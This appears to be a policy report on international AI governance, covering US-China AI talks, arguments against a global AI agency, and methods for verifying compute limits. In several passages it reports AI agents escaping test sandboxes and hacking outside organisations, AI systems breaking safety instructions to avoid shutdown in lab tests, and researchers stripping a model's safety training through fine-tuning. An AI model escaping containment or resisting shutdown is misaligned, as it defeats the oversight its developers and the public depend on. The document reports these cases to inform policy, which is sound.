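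In Shenzhen, Trump told NBC that the two leaders had agreed on at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent described the firmer-sounding military agreement in two ways: that humans must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that chose its own targets in a small skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

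According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's foreign ministry reported that Xi had called for coordination on AI risks and for human control, but its account describes no specific safety mechanism. On the same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. His position leaves room for a bargain with Xi but very little for the wider agreement meant to follow it.

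### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has been building its own institution while talking to the United States. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025, had launched by September 2026, and Xi gave the opening speech. Most headlines were about his call for openness, which observers took to mean models that anyone can download. He also asked for more awareness of risk and expressed some interest in international cooperation on governance. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, he had called for shared governance rules and technical standards.

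The Center for American Progress calls the organisation Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, the Trump administration's international initiative on AI supply chains. That suggests it is meant more to gather partners than to carry out inspections. Xi's speech, as the think tank describes it, did not go as far as Huang's plan for a treaty body that checks compliance.

China's organisation makes OpenAI's plan harder to carry out. With its own global body, China has less reason to join an American one as an ordinary member, and the United States is equally unlikely to join China's. A bilateral dialogue avoids the question of who leads, which may be why it is the only one of these arrangements that both governments have accepted.

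### Excluded countries, interested companies and two leaders

García Herrero (2026) writes in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that the September summit showed that the rest of the world, "Europe included, is not part of the conversation". People in the excluded countries will use AI systems and suffer from their failures. If an American model damages a hospital network in Kenya, the Kenyan government will get no warning from a hotline between Washington and Beijing.

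Supporters of starting with two countries can answer that the others would still benefit from a slower, safer race and could join later, as they joined the NPT. IFP's plan also gives countries with national AI institutes a separate track in the meantime. This is a good answer if the agreement only limits what American and Chinese developers do at the frontier. It is much weaker if the two governments also write the safety standards that everyone else must follow, since countries that had no part in writing them may refuse to adopt them. An agreement that relied on controlling chips would also need other countries in the supply chain, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands.

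OpenAI has a commercial interest in its own proposals, because it sells its products around the world and would find one set of standards cheaper to meet than dozens. If a US-led body wrote benchmarks, it would probably consult the leading American companies. Altman made the February appeal in India, where ChatGPT has more than 100 million weekly users and OpenAI plans to expand its infrastructure with local partners. Reuters reported before the September talks that Washington had floated an idea that would suit the industry even better, in which American and Chinese laboratories would "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks.

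The companies can reply that they need governments because slowing down alone would put any one of them at a disadvantage. After the July hacking incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training, then largely restarted it after strengthening their internal safeguards. Anthropic says it would welcome a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Lawfulness matters because competition law makes it risky for companies to agree among themselves to hold back a product. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all called for slower development at the frontier.

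The companies' motives are a reason to examine what the plan would require of them, though they don't show that the plan is bad. OpenAI's May proposal would subject the company to compulsory tests in the United States but not to any international authority. That falls short of CCTV's demand for third-party audits of American companies, so an agreement with China would probably need to be stricter on OpenAI than its own proposal.

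The agreements so far also depend heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump must leave office in January 2029, and a later president could drop the announced AI measures without breaking a treaty, because they are political understandings. His party has just lost ground in the midterm elections, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and the changing politics in Washington to test the goodwill much sooner.

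Routine contact between officials could make the arrangement last longer. Analysts told CBS News that the September steps mattered because they set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in the title of *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions also provides some precedent for continuity, since it extends the principle that Biden and Xi agreed on in 2024.

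But a working group needs named officials and regular meetings, and the leaders have to divide their attention between AI and trade. Their meeting in Shenzhen lasted an hour. They plan to meet for the fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, less than a month before the current tariff truce expires on 10 January.

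## The case against a global AI agency

The Trump administration will talk to Beijing about AI but refuses any global authority over it. Other opponents of such an authority have different reasons, some of which conflict, so they can't all be combined into one case. Those who want the United States to stay ahead expect AI to transform military power, while those who trust ordinary engineering think today's systems are far too limited for that. Most of the arguments are also much stronger against an inspectorate than against a scientific panel.

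### The nuclear comparison

Afina and Lewis, writing for the London think tank Chatham House in 2023, call the IAEA's inspections "extraordinarily successful", with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception. But they argue that nuclear inspectors have something unusually easy to look for. A nuclear weapon requires special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and routine inspections detect even tiny traces of them. AI is software with countless ordinary uses, and open-source AI is even harder to contain.

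Governments also knew from Hiroshima and Nagasaki how destructive nuclear weapons were, and scientists have since estimated that fewer than 100 of them could make the planet uninhabitable for humans. In 2023 Afina and Lewis saw "no hard scientific evidence" of a comparable risk from AI. They worried that talk of catastrophe was drawing attention away from the people AI was already harming, especially ethnic minorities and people in developing countries.

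Hatz finds further differences in the literature. Governments ran the first nuclear programmes, whereas private companies lead in AI. AI also changes quickly and unpredictably, so an agency's rules could be out of date by the time its members adopted them. Some works in the review conclude that copying any single existing institution would be a mistake.

The claim about evidence is weaker than when it was made, because the danger is no longer purely hypothetical. The UN panel has since warned of possible "catastrophic outcomes", and AI agents have broken into real companies' systems, though neither is comparable to Hiroshima.

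The other differences would make inspection unworkable if dangerous AI needed nothing physical that inspectors could find. Belfield replies that frontier training needs huge data centres. Hatz cites a study of nuclear arms control by Baker, who thought that checks on AI could become manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips. The objection would hold if people could train dangerous systems on ordinary computers, and it already holds for models that developers have published.

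Hatz also replies that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance, since failed nuclear policies such as the Baruch Plan can still serve as warnings. This is a good reason to study nuclear history but a weak argument for copying the IAEA.

The argument would work against a panel only if disagreement about the harm made it pointless to assess the evidence. Afina and Lewis think the opposite, and propose an international body inspired by the IPCC. They would also consider giving the job to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency whose members regularly revise the rules for sharing radio frequencies. Those rules bind governments, so Afina and Lewis are not against international regulation as such. They suggest a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration to decide which products may go on sale, with staged launches and audits.

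### Keeping the lead

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that "we totally reject global governance of AI", Common Dreams reported. He objected to "bureaucracies and centralized control". In September he told the UN Security Council that international dialogue must not drift into global governance, and that he saw no grounds for a pause or new global structures, according to Anadolu's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. President Trump rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI the same week, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

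These statements are mostly about sovereignty. The administration also hopes to shape global norms by keeping America's technological superiority, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, still saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues. The administration also suspects that rivals would use a global body for their own ends. Its AI Action Plan calls for the United States to "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes.

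Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues more fully for an American lead in *2028* (2026), which describes two futures. In the one it prefers, the United States tightens its chip controls and stays 12 to 24 months ahead of China. If an American laboratory then develops a dangerous new capability in 2028, China won't have it until 2029 or 2030, and democracies can use the time to repair their defences and set the rules. In the other future, Chinese companies are only a few months behind, and firms in both countries test their models less before release because they fear losing. Hatz's review offers some support for this concern, since it includes a model of technology races in which closely matched competitors were particularly dangerous.

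Anthropic also gives evidence that Chinese companies evade controls. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. These cases are weaker evidence about compliance with a treaty than they look, because China never agreed to the American controls, and renting chips abroad doesn't violate them, since they cover the sale of chips but not their remote use. But the smuggling does suggest that an inspectorate could lose track of many chips.

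Rivals might also learn from an agency. Inspectors would see valuable designs, and a promise to share AI's benefits could spread dangerous skills. In the nuclear case, India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

Anthropic nevertheless supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and says they go best when the United States is far ahead. *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had proposed a global AI body of its own. The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because a rival two years behind would need longer to catch up by cheating, though it would also have less reason to sign. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping Chinese competitors short of chips.

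This argument works against an inspectorate only if the lead lasts and the leader uses it for safety work, and both are doubtful. Hatz cites Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite its extreme secrecy. Ord concluded that even with security that tight, rival AI teams would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety work at the end. A lead over China would also do nothing to slow the race among American companies, since OpenAI will not wait a year for safety research if Google might overtake it in a month.

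A country that expects to lose permanently may also try sabotage. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power avoids seeking dominance because the others could attack its AI infrastructure. If such attacks are feasible, a commanding lead would be less secure than Anthropic hopes.

A lead in AI does not protect a country from everything that happens abroad. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* asks how American sovereignty would stop a pandemic that someone in another country started with AI's help. A better-defended America would suffer less from such a pandemic, but it would still need other governments to control the models available on their territory.

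The lead argument hardly applies to a scientific panel. It would count against one only if rivals learned secrets from the panel or its findings bound American companies, and neither is true of the UN panel. When Kratsios attacked UN oversight in September 2025, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, answered that regulation "stays where regulation can be done in sovereign jurisdictions", according to *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, an NBC News story. China could still try to influence what a panel writes, but the United States would be better placed to prevent that if it took part.

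### Existing law and better engineering

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, thinks Europe already has the law it needs. In October 2026 she told Reuters that the AI Act could deal with rogue AI systems because it covers a model's whole life and requires companies to assess the model's risks (Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, 2026). Sixty outside experts advise the regulators. The European Commission has asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety measures, and the answers could lead to investigations and fines. Virkkunen also argues that the United States is arriving at the same protections through its courts and state laws (Stan, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*, 2026).

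Virkkunen argues only that Europe doesn't need another law of its own. At about the same time, she called for international safety rules and predicted that reluctant countries would soon change their minds, according to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026).

It is uncertain whether regulators could use the EU's AI Act when a model escapes during a test. The journalist Joana Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, explains that the Act is a product law, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. A company may not have released the model it is testing. The Commission says that a developer's duties begin with the main training run, but legal experts disagree about whether regulators can use their powers before release. Those powers, in force since August, include asking a company to withdraw a model from the European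 market, but the company could answer that it had already shut that model down and was using another.

Reporting has also failed at least once. OpenAI did not file the report the Act required after its models escaped from a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of code. By mid-October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

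Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, blames the hacking on bad engineering. Developers test AI agents in "sandboxes", which are meant to seal them off from real systems. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun told Forlini (2026) that the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He considers the incidents "totally preventable". 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun, speaking in Seoul in October, called an AI takeover science fiction and said that with suitable safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets.

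The psychologist Gary Marcus draws the opposite lesson in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026). After OpenAI's incidents, similar ones at Anthropic convinced him that nobody can trust the current generation of agents. That goes too far, since two companies in a hurry could both build bad sandboxes. But LeCun's explanation is also incomplete. In the laboratory tests that the UN panel describes, AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and a stronger sandbox would not have changed what they tried to do.

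Google has reported a similar incident, so if LeCun is right, three of the world's richest AI companies failed to take elementary precautions. That is usually a reason to have a regulator. His comparison with jets also supports regulation, because airlines don't certify their own planes. But the comparison supports the plan by Trager and colleagues to certify regulators more than it supports sending inspectors into data centres.

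National law could make an inspectorate unnecessary if every country with a frontier developer had strict rules, applied them before release and employed enough people to enforce them. The United States does not yet meet these conditions. In September 2026 six leading companies signed a White House safety accord with no formal means of enforcement, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Marcus wants regulators to recall AI agents as they would a car with defective brakes, which needs no international agency. But a recall can't undo an attack, and the EU has little power over a model that a Californian company uses only in its own laboratory.

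An international scientific panel would be redundant only if national regulators already had good evidence and shared it with everyone. The EU's AI Act has its own expert panel, which suggests that rules alone aren't enough. Most countries outside the main governance discussions would need the UN's panel, though a rich bloc could perhaps manage without it.

### Concentrated power and open models

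An agency that could stop a training run anywhere in the world would hold a power that no institution has today. Its founding states could use that power against rivals, and companies whose experts helped write the standards could use it against new competitors. Hatz notes that plans relying on a "club" of advanced states risk widening global inequality. Under the MIRI draft treaty, today's leading companies could keep selling their existing models while no newcomer could train a competing model.

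Open-weight models would be especially vulnerable to an agency with the power to withdraw unsafe models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and alter the models. Nobody can recall downloaded copies, so the agency would be tempted to stop developers from publishing weights.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that a global agency could harm poorer countries by cutting off the supply of models they can download. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a survey that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the kind of chips AI needs. Countries without such chips can't train an advanced model, but they can download a small one and adapt it to their own languages and laws. If they lost that option, they would have to rent access from foreign companies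 or turn to unmonitored sources.

Gomes also doubts that keeping weights secret would make models safe. Researchers undid the safety training of an OpenAI model with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20, through the company's own paid service. The same result weakens LeCun's assurance in Seoul that developers can adjust models not to give dangerous answers, because customers can undo the adjustment. It is less convincing as an argument for publishing the most powerful models, because a company can monitor its own service and close a customer's account, but can't do so once the weights are on someone else's computer.

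Yet Gomes wants an international body with a role like the IAEA's. It would let model weights circulate but rely on chips that can prove what they are running, and would limit the computing power available for unapproved work. This is a promising way to deal with open weights, but whoever decides which work to approve could abuse that power. Older chips would also escape the system. Gomes recognises both difficulties, listing civil liberties and legacy hardware among the unsolved problems.

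To make the case against an inspectorate, critics would have to show that it would leave power more concentrated than it is now, and that no safeguard could prevent this. Power is already very concentrated, as the UN panel's figures on companies and computing power show. An agency's members could limit its authority with a high threshold, joint decisions and an expiry date. Belfield's threshold would exempt small developers and most open models. The objection is much stronger against the MIRI treaty, which sets a far lower cap, and against Bayer's licensing plan.

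A panel has no power to block a model or protect a company. It could still do harm by presenting one group's opinion as settled science, particularly if its members had undisclosed ties to the industry. That harm would outweigh the panel's value only if governments stopped listening to anyone else. Publishing the members' interests and disagreements, as Tucker and colleagues recommend, would reduce the risk.

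## Whether compliance could be verified

An inspectorate that couldn't catch violators would have few benefits and most of the drawbacks its critics fear. How much it could catch depends on what governments want to forbid and how much access they will give. Inspectors could start counting the chips in declared data centres now, but it is much harder to show a rival government what those chips have been computing without handing over the code and data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, rates rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. The estimate rests on pessimistic assumptions, including that algorithms may improve fast and that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites.

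### IAEA tools that carry over

The IAEA judges a country's nuclear programme by comparing the government's reports with what inspectors collect on site and with public sources such as news reports and scientific papers. To go undetected, a false declaration therefore has to agree with the other evidence. Krawec went through 24 of the agency's tools and asked whether each had an equivalent for AI, how hard that equivalent would be to build, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could start.

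The easiest IAEA tool to copy for AI is a database. Software searches the web for material about nuclear sites and technology and adds new entries twice a day. Each analyst covers a set of countries and spends five minutes to an hour a day correcting the entries. A similar database for AI could collect model releases, patents, company disclosures and records of chip shipments. Krawec rates it highly feasible because researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

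Declarations are harder to adapt to AI. Some states tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, and AI developers do something similar when they publish "system cards", which describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests. Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium rating because companies choose what to disclose. Krawec gives a low rating to a compulsory list of all the hardware in a data centre, modelled on nuclear plants' itemised inventories. Companies know what they own, but no international body has the authority to demand the list.

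Nuclear-weapons treaties provide precedents for monitoring with inspections, seals and cameras, which should also work for AI, at least for keeping track of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report by Scher and Thiergart (2024), describes how inspectors could count the chips at each declared site, check a random sample against a register and leave cameras behind.

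AI has no equivalent of the tools that detect nuclear material itself. Enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can find, but computation leaves no comparable residue. The IAEA's accounting also relies on seals, because an intact seal on a container of plutonium means the contents have not changed. An intact seal on a chip shows where the chip is, but not whether someone has used it to forecast the weather or to train a forbidden model. Many of the unsolved problems in AI verification come from this difference.

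### The kinds of evidence

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), verifiers must confirm both that known chips did what their owners declared and that nobody has a large stock of chips the verifiers don't know about. The main proposals combine several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it could detect | Readiness | Secrets it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
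| Chip supply records | Chips that go missing between factory and data centre | A register could start within a year | Who owns how many chips, and roughly where |
| Satellite images and power data | Undeclared data centres above about 10 megawatts | Usable now | Little that a rival can't already see |
| Declared workloads, with samples re-run | False claims about what a cluster computed | Pilot projects only | Code and data, unless a neutral facility does the checking |
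| On-site inspection | Missing, extra or altered hardware | Usable now | The size, layout and equipment of a site |
| Hardware that records or limits its own use | Undeclared or excessive computation | About five to eight years from development to wide use | Little, if the security holds |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Usable now | Potentially anything the staff know |

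### Finding the chips

The supply chain for new chips is concentrated enough to monitor. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that TSMC dominates the packaging that joins this memory to the processor. A register could follow each chip from these factories to a data centre, and if tracking failed, governments could halt production. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that this power to withhold chips lets governments tie verification to enforcement, but also makes chips a contested subject.

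Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the remainder too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Smaller firms are probably using many of those for ordinary work, but others may have been smuggled. Gomes cites a network, since broken up by American prosecutors, that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

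Chips could also help prove their location. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded challenge, and because no signal travels faster than light, the delay before the reply sets an upper limit on the distance. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The owner would reveal only a rough location. But each chip identifies itself with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect the key well enough against a government with physical access to the chip. In 2024 they expected secure versions to take at least two more years.

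Satellites can look for undeclared sites without anyone's permission. They work well for data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, the power that 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need. (Researchers use the H100, released in 2022, as a yardstick for other chips.) A data centre of that size has cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment resembles that of hospitals and hotels, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

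The 10,000-chip limit comes from a single study of public data. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but the limit assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verifiers could not fully rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the largest would be difficult to hide. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rely mainly on tracking chips and search for secret data centres as a supplement.

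### How many chips a forbidden run would need

The threshold in an agreement determines how small a site inspectors have to find. Take a chip that can perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of an H100, and suppose that training uses 40% of that capacity:

10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 operations per chip per day

10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

About 29,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. A run of 10^24 operations would need about 290 chips over the same period. At the other extreme, Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals, one by Miotti and colleagues and one by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, that would ban only runs above 10^27.

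| Threshold | Where it appears | Chips needed for 100 days | Chips needed if each is five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Ban in the MIRI draft treaty | 290 | 58 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk | 2,900 | 580 |
| 10^26 | Oversight by Belfield's agency | 29,000 | 5,800 |
| 10^27 | Bans proposed by Miotti and by Aguirre | 290,000 | 58,000 |

A run at Belfield's threshold would need a site almost three times as large as the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect, but a run at the MIRI cap would need only about 0.3 megawatts. Researchers estimated in 2023 that the world had between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and many ordinary commercial buildings use as much power. Satellites would be almost useless at that scale, so verifying the MIRI cap would depend on chip records and informants. A million untraced H100s could carry out about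 35 runs of 10^26 operations at once, or more than 3,000 runs of 10^24.

The MIRI draft's rule on clusters of more than 16 H100s is meant to close this gap. At the speed in this example, 16 chips would need five years to reach 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues estimate two years, which implies that each chip does about 2.5 times as much useful work as this example assumes.

Newer chips make the sites smaller. A chip five times as fast as an H100 that used twice as much power would cut the power needed for a 10^26 run from 29 megawatts to about 12, which is close to the limit of what satellites can reliably detect. An agreement can account for faster chips by counting in H100 equivalents, as the MIRI draft does. But satellites detect buildings and cooling equipment, so they become less useful as chips improve.

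### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they could balance a data centre's books somewhat as the IAEA balances a plutonium plant's:

unexplained chip-days = chips × days − chip-days of verified work

A data centre with 100,000 chips has 10 million chip-days to account for in 100 days. A run of 10^26 operations takes 2.9 million chip-days, so inspectors could rule one out by verifying a little over 71% of the work. To rule out a run of 10^24 operations, they would have to verify 99.7%. A low threshold therefore makes known chips much harder to monitor and hidden chips harder to find.

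To verify a computation, inspectors need evidence that the declared code and data produced the declared result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for collecting this evidence. It sits on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world and computes a "hash" of all the data that passes through. A hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered the data, but it does not reveal what the data were. The inspectors keep the hashes, and the data centre's owner keeps the data. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the owner has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the computation.

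If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is. The owner can monitor the line that carries the hashes to make sure nothing else leaks to the inspectors. The device would make it hard to send the results of a secret computation out through the cables, but it wouldn't prevent the computation itself. Guards or cameras would have to block other ways out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device.

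The secure facility is a bigger problem, because both governments must trust it with their most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together. One government would supply encrypted data, the other would supply its tests, and only the results would leave the centre. How to build and secure such a centre is still a research question, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

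Cruder methods reveal less about an owner's work but provide weaker evidence of compliance. Ansari reports that software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, using signs such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested it on owners trying to mislead it. Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

### Inspectors, hardware and staff

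On-site inspection is the only one of the six verification methods in Ansari's taxonomy ready to use now. But it takes a lot of labour and shows a site only at the time of the visit. The most thorough version would combine surprise visits with continuous monitoring and destructive testing of sample hardware, and nobody can yet do all of that. Governments will also hesitate to admit foreign inspectors to buildings that hold other secrets. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI chips away from advanced military equipment now, so that inspections are easier to accept later.

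Even friendly negotiations could stall over the number of inspections. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many on-site inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests should allow each year. The United States wanted seven, and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside, but not underground tests. An AI agreement might likewise end up covering only what states can detect without many inspections, which would favour a high threshold.

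Better hardware could replace some of the visits. Ansari rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. These include counters that record a chip's operations, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, and built-in off-switches. Leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and enough chips would have them about four years after that. The H100 already has a protected mode that can certify which code it ran without revealing the data, but according to Ansari this does not yet work across several chips at once, and frontier training uses thousands.

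Rival governments would also have to trust the chips. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China could not be sure that an American chip had no hidden function. They see more promise in separate devices attached to a data centre's network. Two countries could make these together from older, simpler chips, possibly in as little as several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues add that some versions would fit hardware that companies already own.

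Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as cheating costs a company more than complying and a government that attacks its own chips leaves evidence that inspectors can find. A state laboratory could open and alter a few chips, but doing it to thousands would be extremely expensive. A flaw planted in the design before production would be more dangerous, since every chip would have it. Off-switches would also add to worries about concentrated power, since whoever controlled them could shut down another country's AI industry.

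Interviews and whistleblowers could reveal things no sensor covers, such as an undeclared site. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use. Both methods depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are, so they should be better at exposing a huge secret project than a small one. Staff can also disclose far more than verifiers need, so the programmes would have to be confidential and limited to violations. Harack and colleagues think evidence from staff is too unreliable to support an agreement by itself, but note that governments could start collecting it comparatively quickly.

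Baker and colleagues expect that several of these methods could eventually each be enough to verify compliance, so that the failure of one would not ruin the system. Until then, a determined state could probably get around the technical methods. Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often make up for missing technology. An agreement made in the next year or two would therefore depend mostly on inspectors and staff, and the governments that signed it would have to expose more of their secrets than governments that waited for better tools.

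### Where verification is weakest

As algorithms improve, training a model takes fewer chips, which makes hidden sites harder to find. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 29,000 chips to train in 100 days would take about 9,600 a year later and 3,200 the year after that. Even 9,600 is too few for satellites to detect reliably. An agreement could lower its threshold to keep up, but inspectors would then have to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would fail first as thresholds fell. Registers of new chips and monitoring of known ones would work for longer, because they track each chip individually.

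Developers may also be able to spread a training run over many sites. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, at ordinary internet speeds across several continents. It is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the most advanced ones. If they can, inspectors would have to cover much smaller data centres, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that even groups of about 5,000 chips could matter. Harack and colleagues' five-year estimate already allows for this, provided the agreement also covers small data centres.

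Chip records offer almost no protection against a model that people can copy. According to Gomes, the Hugging Face platform hosted more than two million public models by 2025. People can run reduced versions of some on home computers. For models that are still secret, the Institute for Progress recommends that American agencies agree on guidelines for preventing theft and test them in a government facility.

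Most of the proposed checks deal with training, but what people do with a finished model matters too. Using more computing power per question can make a model more capable, and light retraining can change it considerably, typically with less than 1% of the original training compute. Ansari finds no comprehensive plan for overseeing the compute used to run models. An agreement to slow automated AI research would need such a plan, since that research consists largely of running finished models.

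Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model inside one closely guarded data centre and monitoring how people use it there. That could work for the few most advanced models, as long as their developers never publish them. They also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips so that the groups can run models for users but can't train a large one together. Distributed training might defeat this measure, which in any case wouldn't limit what existing models did.

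In a 2026 working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, Koonin argues that the verification problem makes enforcement fundamentally different for AI than for earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. Koonin thinks governments can regulate domestic uses of AI much more easily than they can control frontier development. This argument seems right for published models and for thresholds as low as MIRI's. AI differs less from nuclear technology when a training run needs tens of thousands of registered chips and as much electricity as a small town.

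### What auditors could check, and who is testing it

The legal scholars Martin and Kelly are more hopeful. Their paper *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) holds that states can constrain both the development and the deployment of frontier AI in ways that can be "verified, reported, and independently audited". It builds on *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), which argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Harack and colleagues compare unverified agreements to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. If that comparison is right, restraint stays rational only while each country expects to catch the other cheating, so much of the argument in Part I depends on the claim in Part II that restraint can be verified.

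The claim that audits could verify compliance is easier to defend for large training runs than for deployment. An auditor with enough access could already count a company's chips, read its records and interview its staff. But confirming to a rival government that the model in daily use is the one that passed the safety tests would require technology still in development.

Some of that technology is now in trials. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, explains the work in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. It gives three examples of claims that a government might want to check:

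- a group of chips is only running models, not training them
- the model in use is a particular one that has passed certain tests
- a training run is following the agreed code and data

Amodo is building a pilot that records network traffic and re-runs the work on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing has set up a test site on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. Both companies would benefit if governments bought such systems, so the published failures will be better evidence than either company's optimism. Both projects also use far fewer than 29,000 chips.

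Amodo points to the Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites and measured the force of a nuclear explosion at each. A treaty limiting underground tests had been waiting for ratification since 1974, partly because the Americans doubted they could verify it. It came into force in 1990 with stronger checks. The United States and China could try something similar with one small cluster each before agreeing on any limit.

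## Whether states would join and obey

Better detection helps only if governments agree to inspections and have something to lose if inspectors catch them cheating. Both depend on what a government expects to gain by breaking the rules. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the connection.

### When cheating pays

Suppose a government has signed an AI agreement and is deciding whether to start a secret project. If nobody notices, it gains B. If inspectors catch it, it gains nothing and suffers a penalty, S. The chance of detection is p. If keeping the agreement is worth zero, then:

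expected value of cheating = (1 − p) × B − p × S

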